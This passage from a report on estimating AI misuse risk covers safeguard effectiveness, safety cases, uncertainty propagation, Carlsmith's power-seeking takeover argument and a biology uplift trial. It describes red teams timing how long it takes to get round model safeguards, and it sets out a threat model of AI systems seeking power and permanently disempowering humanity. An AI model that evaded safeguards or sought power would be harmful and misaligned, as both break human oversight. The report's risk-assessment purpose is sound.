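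The Institute's charts show 95% confidence intervals for the medians, but these are of limited help. The text does not give them as numbers, and like the interval in the 272-expert Delphi study, they reflect the choice of sample, not the range of individual opinions, which is usually wider. If the medians with and without safeguards could each be a quarter too high or too low, the reduction in total risk could be anywhere from 47% to 81%. Respondents may disagree partly because they lack shared evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw a trial's results and one another's answers.

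We also can't infer from the 68% what the median expert thinks about safeguards, because the median with safeguards and the median without them may come from different people. The two invented panels below both have medians of 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them.

| Expert | Panel 1: risk without → with safeguards | Panel 1: reduction | Panel 2: risk without → with safeguards | Panel 2: reduction |
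|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% → 0.4% | 20% | 1.0% → 0.9% | 10% |
| B | 1.25% → 1.0% | 20% | 1.25% → 0.1% | 92% |
| C | 5% → 0.2% | 96% | 5% → 0.4% | 92% |
| Median | 1.25% → 0.4% | 20% | 1.25% → 0.4% | 92% |

The ratio of the medians implies a 68% reduction for both panels, but the median expert expects a reduction of 20% in one and 92% in the other. Analysts should therefore calculate each expert's reduction before taking the median. In a simulation, they can also draw the risk and the reduction from the same expert in each run, as SaferAI does with its coefficients.

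The survey's condition also assumes that the safeguards are widely adopted. If a developer protects its own models but people can download others of similar ability, the condition is only partly met, and the 68% would be too high. The 0.4% covers the whole package of safeguards, so analysts who want an estimate for one of them will have to ask about it separately.

### Effectiveness in safety cases

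A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the AI system isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the system could be dangerous but argues that safeguards keep the risk low, so the case depends on an estimate of how well those safeguards work.

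Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. They treat a safeguard as a delay instead of assuming that it stops a fixed percentage of attempts. A red team paid by the developer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. The developer adds that time to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected assistant. The risk is then:

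Expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, and p(t) is the chance of success after t months of work. The average is over the lengths of time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

In the invented example below, the safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so 12 months of work with the protected assistant achieves as much as 6 months with an unprotected one.

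| Time before giving up | People per 100 attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected successes | | 1.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

The unprotected assistant adds 4.7 successes and the protected one adds 1.3, so the safeguards remove 72% of the added risk. If 40 of the 100 people would instead persist for a year, with 30 giving up after one month and 30 after three, the safeguards would still double the time but remove only 59% of the added risk. Their effectiveness depends on both the delay, which the red team can measure, and the attackers' patience, which someone has to judge.

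| Input to Clymer and colleagues' model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, time people will spend, damage per success | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with unprotected AI, and requests made per day | Experts' judgement, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Measurement by the red team, which the developer adjusts and extrapolates |
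| Extra time that account bans cost an attacker | A separate test, with experts' judgement about illegal methods |

Experts also judge whether the measurements are relevant. They decide whether the harmful requests resemble those a real attacker would make, and whether the model's assumptions err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to the model's details.

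Clymer and colleagues also use the model to estimate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who responds within one month would be in time. The simulation assumes that attempts continue at the same rate after the failure becomes known. If the news encourages more people to try, the risk could cross the limit sooner. The three-month estimate also assumes that attacks take a long time to prepare, and they leave faster threats as an open problem.

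Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, estimate how confident a reader should be that a safety claim is true. Their example is part of an inability case for cyber attacks, in which the developer promises to take its system offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. These claims and their supporting assumptions make seven components. If the components are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

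Some claims in a safety case rest on measurements, such as the AI system's test score, while others need forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues propose a simulated Delphi panel for these forecasts, but they doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in them.

Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent causes opposite errors for claims and for layered safeguards. If the same competent team is responsible for detection and shutdown, the claims about both are likely to be true together, so multiplying their probabilities understates confidence in the case. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that share a weakness overstates their protection, because they are likely to fail together.

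Confidence in a safeguard also differs from its effectiveness. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, but there is a 5% chance that it might stop none. The expected share of attempts that get through could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. In that case, an analyst who entered 0.99 as the safeguard's effectiveness in a risk model would understate this share about sixfold.

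### From the test to the field

If a safeguard blocks all 200 independent attempts to get past it in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attackers and requests like those in the test.

Safeguards may perform worse in the field than in tests for several reasons. After release, far more people look for weaknesses, and they share what they find. Testers may be bored or may own shares in the company, so Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them bonuses for success and giving them no equity. The tested safeguards may also differ from those in the released product. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an emergency shutdown that works in a drill but that staff might not carry out under pressure.

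Tests can also make a safeguard look too weak. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices in their model, and let them attempt the requests in any order, which a real attacker could not always do. They do this to set a lower limit on the safeguard's effectiveness. Using that limit as a best guess would overstate the risk, and they accept that overly cautious tests may "cry wolf".

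Field records have a different weakness, because the successful attempts that matter are the hardest to detect. Suppose a developer logs 900 blocked attempts and 10 that got through, which suggests that the safeguard stops 98.9% of attempts. If the developer detects only one in ten successful attempts, 100 got through, and the safeguard stops 90%.

Several kinds of evidence should lower an estimate of effectiveness:

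- Outsiders find a weakness that the test missed, particularly if it affects more than one layer.
- Blocked users turn up on other systems, or people can download a model of similar ability.
- The layers turn out to rely on the same AI model or data.
- The developer changes the safeguard, or puts it on a more capable system, without repeating the test.

Some safeguards do not weaken as AI improves. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider which safeguards would remain effective however capable the AI system is, and the analyst can record those separately.

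The size of the reduction should depend on how much evidence supported the old estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates a safeguard's effectiveness at 0.9 and gives that estimate the same weight as a test in which the safeguard stopped nine of ten attempts. In a more realistic test, it stops 14 of 20. Adding the results gives 23 out of 30, or 0.77. If the developer has replaced the underlying AI model since the first estimate, the old evidence deserves less weight. Counting it as two attempts instead of ten lowers the estimate to 0.72.

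## Multiplying uncertain coefficients

After giving each coefficient a range, the analyst has to find the range of the product. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives too wide a range, because independent errors rarely all go the same way. Multiplying only the best guesses gives no range, and the result is often well below the expected harm.

### How ranges combine

In the invented example from the first section, the expected harm was $3 million a year. Suppose three of its coefficients are uncertain. The 90% range for the intent weight runs from a tenth of the best guess to ten times it, the uplift factor could be three times too high or too low, and the harm per success could be off by a factor of two. Assume the three are independent and each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution.

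Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The 90% range of a normal curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle. If a coefficient's range is k-fold either way, the standard deviation of its logarithm is therefore:

s = ln(k) ÷ 1.645

| | k | s | s² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent weight | 10 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 76% |
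| Uplift factor | 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Harm per success | 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 7% |
| Product | 14 | 1.61 | 2.58 | 100% |

To get the bottom row, we add the three variances, take the square root to get 1.61, and convert back with e^(1.645 × 1.61), which is about 14. The 90% range for the expected harm runs from about $210,000 to $42 million. Multiplying the ends of the ranges instead would give $50,000 to $180 million, a factor of 60 in either direction, which is roughly a 99% range.

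The product's range is not much wider than the range of the intent weight alone. When one coefficient is very uncertain, it largely determines the uncertainty of the result, and several moderately uncertain ones add little.

### Mean and median

The $3 million is now the median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher:

Mean = median × e^(s² ÷ 2)

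With s² at 2.58, the mean is $10.9 million, or 3.6 times the median, because very high values pull it up. About 79% of the distribution lies below the mean, and the top 5% contributes nearly half of the mean's value.

An analyst who multiplies median estimates and calls the result "expected harm" would therefore understate the actual expected harm by a factor of 3.6. Multiplying the means gives the correct value if the coefficients are independent.

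The mean is the right number for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because it fully counts the rare, very large losses. But it depends heavily on the part of the distribution that experts know least about. If the range for the intent weight were twentyfold either way instead of tenfold, the median would stay at $3 million and the mean would double.

A report should therefore give both numbers, the range, and the chance of exceeding any relevant limit. Suppose a regulator limits expected loss to $10 million a year. The mean is over the limit, but there is a 77% chance that the true expected loss is under it. The regulator has to say in advance whether it will judge by the mean or by the chance of exceeding the limit.

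### Monte Carlo simulation

The formulas above work only when the model multiplies independent lognormal factors. They fail if the model also adds up several groups of attackers, or includes a mitigation effectiveness that has to stay between 0 and 1. Monte Carlo simulation handles these cases too:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain coefficient.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
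3. Put the values into the model and record the result.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times.
5. Sort the results, then read off the mean, the median and the 5% and 95% points.

One run of the example might draw an intent weight of 1 in 400, an uplift factor of 2.1 and a harm of $14 million per success. With the other coefficients fixed, that gives $7.4 million a year. Another run might draw 1 in 3,000, 4.0 and $8 million, which gives $1.1 million.

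Estimating the mean accurately takes many runs because it depends on rare, large results. In this example, its standard error is about 11% with 1,000 runs and about 1% with 100,000. Extra runs make the arithmetic more precise but don't reduce the experts' uncertainty.

### Which coefficient deserves more research

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty, so that developers can direct new evaluations at them. Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to find these sources. In the one-at-a-time version, the analyst changes one coefficient from its low value to its high value, keeps the others at their best guesses, and records how much the result changes.

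Varying one coefficient at a time is quick, but it can miss a coefficient that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the model calculates the harm that AI *adds* as the baseline harm multiplied by (u − 1), and the best guess for the uplift factor u is 1. The added harm is then zero whatever the intent weight, so the intent weight appears not to matter. If u were 3, the intent weight would matter a great deal.

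Variance-based analysis lets all the coefficients vary at once. To find the share of the output's variance that one coefficient explains alone, the analyst fixes that coefficient at a value, averages the output over the others, and repeats this for many values. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. A second measure also includes the coefficient's interactions with the others.

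| | Harm when only this coefficient moves | Share of variance, log scale | Share in dollars, alone | Share in dollars, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent weight | $0.3 million to $30 million | 76% | 50% | 93% |
| Uplift factor | $1 million to $9 million | 17% | 5% | 39% |
| Harm per success | $1.5 million to $6 million | 7% | 2% | 18% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every coefficient involved in it. A product has no interactions on the log scale, so the shares on that scale are easier to explain.

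The intent weight ranks first on all the measures here. Narrowing its range from tenfold to about threefold would reduce the product's range from 14-fold to about 6-fold. Knowing both of the other coefficients exactly would reduce it only to tenfold.

A coefficient that contributes a large share of the variance is worth researching only if the research is possible and its result could change a decision. Suppose a second safeguard would cost $4 million a year and halve the remaining harm, currently estimated at $10.9 million. On present knowledge it is worth buying, because it would prevent about $5.5 million of harm, a net gain of $1.5 million. If the analyst could learn the true intent weight first, she would buy the safeguard only when the harm prevented exceeded its cost, and the average net gain would rise to $3.2 million. Learning the intent weight is therefore worth up to $1.8 million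 a year. The same calculation gives $0.6 million for the uplift factor and $0.3 million for the harm per success.

These are upper limits, because they assume that the research gives an exact answer. No study is likely to do that for intent, but a trial can at least measure uplift, so a good trial costing $200,000 might be the better purchase. If the safeguard cost only $100,000 a year, she would buy it after almost any finding, so even perfect knowledge of the intent weight would be worth only about $500 a year.

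### Coefficients that rise together

The calculations so far assume the coefficients are independent, which is doubtful for AI misuse. A more capable system may raise the chance of success, attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and let attackers choose larger targets. If the uplift factor turned out to be higher than expected, an analyst would have reason to raise the other two estimates too. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

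Correlation adds a term to the variance for each pair of coefficients. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of two coefficients, the extra term is 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂. The next table uses the same correlation for all three pairs.

| Correlation | Range, either way | Median | Mean | 95% point | Chance above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14-fold | $3 million | $11 million | $42 million | 1.5% |
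| 0.5 | 31-fold | $3 million | $27 million | $94 million | 4.7% |
| 1 | 60-fold | $3 million | $66 million | $180 million | 8% |

A correlation of 0.5 more than doubles the mean and triples the chance of a loss above $100 million. It does not change the median, so an analyst who reports only the median would miss the problem. Shared causes of failure weaken layered safeguards in much the same way.

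Correlation can also reduce the spread. If AI mostly attracts unskilled people, a high intent weight may go with a low chance of success. If only the intent weight and the uplift factor were correlated, at −0.5, the product's range would narrow from 14-fold to about 8-fold.

Touzet and colleagues list two tools for modelling dependence. A copula combines separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen pattern of dependence, and a Bayesian network sets out which quantities influence which others. Both need further numbers that someone has to estimate by judgement. Two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often extreme values occur together, so the choice of copula also matters.

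It is often easier to ask experts to estimate intent, success and harm for a named level of AI capability, the common cause, so that they don't have to guess how capability links the three. Drawing all the coefficients in a run from the same expert, as SaferAI does, also preserves some experts' tendency to be pessimistic about everything.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Long chains of probabilities raise the same issues. The best-known chain in AI risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and that this will destroy humanity's long-term potential. The chain has six premises, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

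| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
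| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% in a note that gives only the new total. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh is enough to reach 10%, so the revision would not have required a large change in his views.

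He described the numbers as unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he entered low values and then high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Others have put their own numbers into the argument. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported getting 3% before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then revising it to about 4%. A panel of superforecasters later gave 1%. They were far more optimistic about the last three premises, with 25%, 5% and 40%. Those three figures multiply to 0.5%, and the other premises can only lower the product, so the panel's total is at least twice the product of its answers. That can happen if each figure is a median, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

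### The multiple-stage dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophic risk from AI, argues that estimates of this kind tend to be too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and describes three ways it could apply to his estimate.

People may fail to update on the earlier premises when estimating later ones. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives the correct total of 26%.

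People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the resulting error compounds with each added step. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten will happen about 60% of the time, but someone who considers 95% overconfident and says 80% for each step will get 11%.

The conclusion may also be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith agrees that this is so for his argument, and therefore calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

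Defenders of the method reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that mistakes come from treating an optional step as necessary or forgetting that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith adds that using fewer premises is also risky, because a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

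*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of about 10%, but someone who considers 1% too dismissive and assigns 5% to each will get 40%.

Yudkowsky's objection shows that multiplying a long chain of probabilities can give too low a result, but not that Carlsmith's 5% is too low. That depends on whether he properly conditioned each probability on the earlier steps. One test is to describe a world in which the earlier steps have already happened, then ask for the later probabilities again. Another is to ask what would have to go right for humanity to stay in control. If safety needs six things that each have an 80% chance, the same multiplication gives safety about a 26% chance, which makes disaster the likely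 outcome.

### Distributions instead of point estimates

In 2022 a health economist reanalysed Carlsmith's argument using distributions. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His premises were similar to Carlsmith's, but he assumed that advanced AI would be built and removed the 2070 deadline. He then ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why nobody has found alien civilisations.

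Multiplying the survey's central answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI system out of human control. Slightly more than half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The economist summarised the results by the geometric mean of their odds, which was equivalent to a 1.6% chance, and concluded that people concerned about AI had overestimated the risk because they ignored their own uncertainty.

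The distribution really is lopsided, because one low probability is enough to make the product small, and high probabilities elsewhere cannot make up for it when none can exceed 1. If the distribution describes what people believe, most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous.

The probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of the simulated results, about 9.7%, not 1.6%. If 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6%. For example, suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 20% risk. The probability of catastrophe is then about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%.

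The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from the type of average used, not from uncertainty. The 18.7% was calculated by multiplying geometric means of odds, which were higher than the ordinary means for these answers. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however wide the distributions are. Putting independent ranges around Carlsmith's six probabilities would therefore leave his 5% unchanged as long as the means stayed the same.

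The weakest assumption in the reanalysis is that answers to different questions are independent. Mixing answers from different people ignores any tendency of a respondent to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%, though missing answers may explain some of the difference. The lowest results also came from a few respondents. After he removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

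The reanalysis therefore supports reporting the whole distribution and looking for the premise that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones. In the survey, that premise was largely whether people could contain a system trying to take power. The reanalysis gives no good reason to replace a 10% estimate with 1.6%.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Everything so far concerns parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values in a given equation. Structural uncertainty is about whether the equation is right. The model may leave out a route to harm, treat an optional step as necessary, or ignore how attackers respond to success. Widening the ranges of the existing coefficients does not correct these errors, because a simulation can only cover the routes the modeller included.

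The definition of the outcome is also part of the structure. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that defining the risk from misaligned AI narrowly moves some dangers into a different category. This lowers the estimate without making the world any safer. Giving an estimate for the broader category as well lets readers see this.

Changing the structure can also lower an estimate. The economist's reanalysis assumed a fixed order of events. In a follow-up, he allowed researchers to solve the problem of controlling AI either before or after a dangerous system appeared, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. He had also tried merging the six premises into four, which hardly changed the geometric mean. That checks whether the estimate depends on how finely the model divides one route, but not whether the model leaves out other routes.

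If an analyst can describe a rival model, she can give each model a probability and take a weighted average of the results. Suppose the known route to a catastrophe has a 5% chance of leading to it, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that a second, independent route exists, with a 10% chance of leading to it. If the second route exists, the total risk is 14.5%, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 14.5%, or about 7.9%.

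The 30% and the 10% are guesses about something that nobody has modelled, so they deserve less trust than the 5%. She should publish the 5% and the 14.5% next to the average and describe the missing route in enough detail for someone else to look for it.

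## Checking estimates against results

A risk model's arithmetic can be correct even if every coefficient is wrong, so an analyst has to check the estimates against what happened. The only way to test a coefficient itself is to compare it with a trial or with recorded incidents. The analyst can also test the experts who supplied it by counting how often their ranges contain the true value, scoring their forecasts, or asking them the same question again.

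### Coverage, scores and asking again

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for 12 quantities. If she is well calibrated, about 11 of the ranges should contain the true value, but she still has an 11% chance of three or more misses. An overconfident expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has about a 25% chance of two or fewer misses. A dozen questions can therefore expose only gross overconfidence. The test is even weaker if all 12 questions concern the same trial, because one surprise can make most of the answers wrong at once.

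Since very wide ranges also achieve good coverage, scoring rules reward informative forecasts as well as correct ones. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

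The Brier score is little help in checking forecasts of rare catastrophes. After a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009. Both scores are close to zero, which is a perfect score, although one forecast is ten times the other.

Most coefficients are quantities, so experts give quantiles instead of a single probability. The quantile score, also called pinball loss, handles these. If x is the forecast for quantile level q and y is the true value, then:

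Score = q × (y − x) if y is at or above x

Score = (1 − q) × (x − y) if y is below x

Lower scores are again better. The score for a median is half its distance from the true value. Suppose two forecasters both expect a 27% success rate, but one gives a 90% range of 10% to 45% and the other 2% to 60%. Their total scores for the 5% quantile, the median and the 95% quantile are as follows.

| True success rate | Narrow range | Wide range |
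|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 17.8 | 13.9 |

The narrow range wins when the forecast is right and loses when the truth falls outside it.

Checking whether an expert's estimates are consistent can reveal errors even when the true value is unknown, though consistent estimates can still all be wrong. One way is to ask the same question again. If an expert gives 2% in March and 8% in June without having learned anything new, at least one answer is badly off, and the gap shows how unstable her judgement is. Conditional questions allow a similar check. Suppose a forecaster thinks a planned trial is equally likely to find a large effect or none, and that her estimate of the annual risk would become 0.7% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Her estimate today should be the average, 0.4%. If she says 0.3%, she needs to change at least one of her numbers.

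### A trial with forecasts made in advance

Experts who estimate an uplift factor almost never see it measured. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one exception, a randomised trial run by the research non-profit Active Site. Righetti, whose risk model appears in earlier sections, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

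From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks working alone on five tasks. Three core tasks together modelled the steps needed to make a virus, and the main outcome was success at all three. The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

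The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The last column is the sum of the quantile scores of each group's two medians.

| | Success without language models | Success with them | Ratio | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 13.6 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
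| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 29.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | |

Five novices succeeded without language models and four with them, a difference far from statistically significant. The ratio of 0.79 suggests that the models made novices less likely to succeed, but two more successes in the language-model group would have raised it to 1.2. The 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes the forecasters' 2.25, so the main result does not rule out the uplift they expected.

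The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecasters' 27% success rate for novices with language models. If that rate were correct, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials. The result is consistent with their 12% forecast for the other group, since five or fewer of 76 people would then succeed about 9% of the time. The forecast for novices with language models was about five times the observed rate, because the forecast baseline was 1.8 times the observed one and the forecast ratio between the groups was 2.8 times the observed one.

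Low success rates also left the trial underpowered. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters' medians imply a 2.7-fold rise in the odds, which the trial could easily have missed.

To get more from the data, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between participants. The estimated uplift factor was 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. These estimates exceed 1 because the language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

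The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered main outcome. An analyst who needs an uplift factor for novices using mid-2025 models should still prefer 1.3 and its range to 0.79, which is based on nine people who succeeded.

The results for separate tasks also show that a modeller who ignores the links between steps can underestimate overall success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for the three core tasks of 69%, 16% and 18% with language models, and 55%, 18% and 12% without. Multiplying these rates predicts that 2.0% and 1.2% of participants would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 2.6 and 5.5 times as high, probably because the more able participants tended to succeed throughout, and because nobody could attempt the last task without first succeeding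 at cell culture. Multiplying the rates would also have given an uplift factor of 1.7.

Which group of forecasters did best depends on the coefficient. The superforecasters came closest on the success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the virologists' medians imply an uplift factor of 1.3, almost exactly the Bayesian estimate, because they greatly overestimated how well novices would do both with and without help, and the two errors largely cancelled in the ratio. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, though the order held in more than three quarters of the Forecasting Research Institute's resamples of the data.

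A risk model could use the trial for one coefficient, the effect of AI on novices' success in a laboratory equipped by someone else. The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task is far below the elevenfold rise in laboratory success that Righetti assumed for STEM graduates. His scenario concerns a hypothetical AI system, so this gap doesn't refute it, but it would be wrong to describe the scenario as the measured effect of the models available in 2025.

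### How the result changed the risk estimates

The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

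Novices in a laboratory account for only part of the risk, which may be why such a large surprise changed the estimate so little. The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest how large that part is. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

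These figures nearly fit a straight line in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk don't depend on novices' skills and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to their success rate. A fivefold increase in that rate gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. Two thirds of the starting risk would then come from other sources that the question also counted, such as trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents. An analyst who multiplied the whole 0.3% by an uplift factor of 5 would get 1.5%, about twice the forecasters' answer.

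The forecasters' predictions for future trials are easier to check. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of novices to succeed with language models if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. Such close agreement may mean that the forecasters had all moved towards the same published number, so it is a poor guide to how uncertain each of them should be.

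### Underestimating AI and overestimating its effects

Forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake about AI's progress in tests, underestimating it. In 2022 the Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for near-term milestones and long-term catastrophes. By mid-2025 the answers to four questions about AI progress were known. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. For one of those outcomes, an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

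The Institute similarly concluded from its 2026 expert panel that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants in the 2025 survey on biological risk thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

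The novices in Active Site's laboratory that summer had access to the same model, o3. Forecasters had underestimated what it could do in a written test, and other forecasters then overestimated how much it and similar models would help people with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift only on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on those tasks as novices with the internet alone. An analyst who used that figure for laboratory work instead of 1.42 would nearly triple the estimated risk.

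So errors about benchmarks do not predict even the direction of errors about uplift. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI, but raising every uplift estimate to compensate would have made the laboratory forecasts worse. Superforecasters were less accurate than specialists on AI progress but more accurate on the trial, which is a practical reason to doubt weighting forecasters by their answers to seed questions from a neighbouring subject.

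If AI keeps improving on benchmarks faster than forecasters expect, laboratory uplift could also arrive sooner than their 11% estimate for 2030 implies. The trial covers only one point in time, so it cannot settle whether this will happen.

The step from uplift to actual harm is even harder to check, because no large outbreak has occurred against which to score the forecasts. Researchers can only check whether the estimates are consistent with each other, and two of them appear to conflict. In the 2025 survey, the median expert said that the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After AI had matched them, the median estimate of the 77 forecasters was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The two groups contained different people and answered slightly different questions, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat a conditional forecast as the current risk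 as soon as the condition is met.

### Trials with newer models

As of October 2026, there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites the mid-2025 trial for this kind of evidence. Two other recent trials cover different kinds of uplift.

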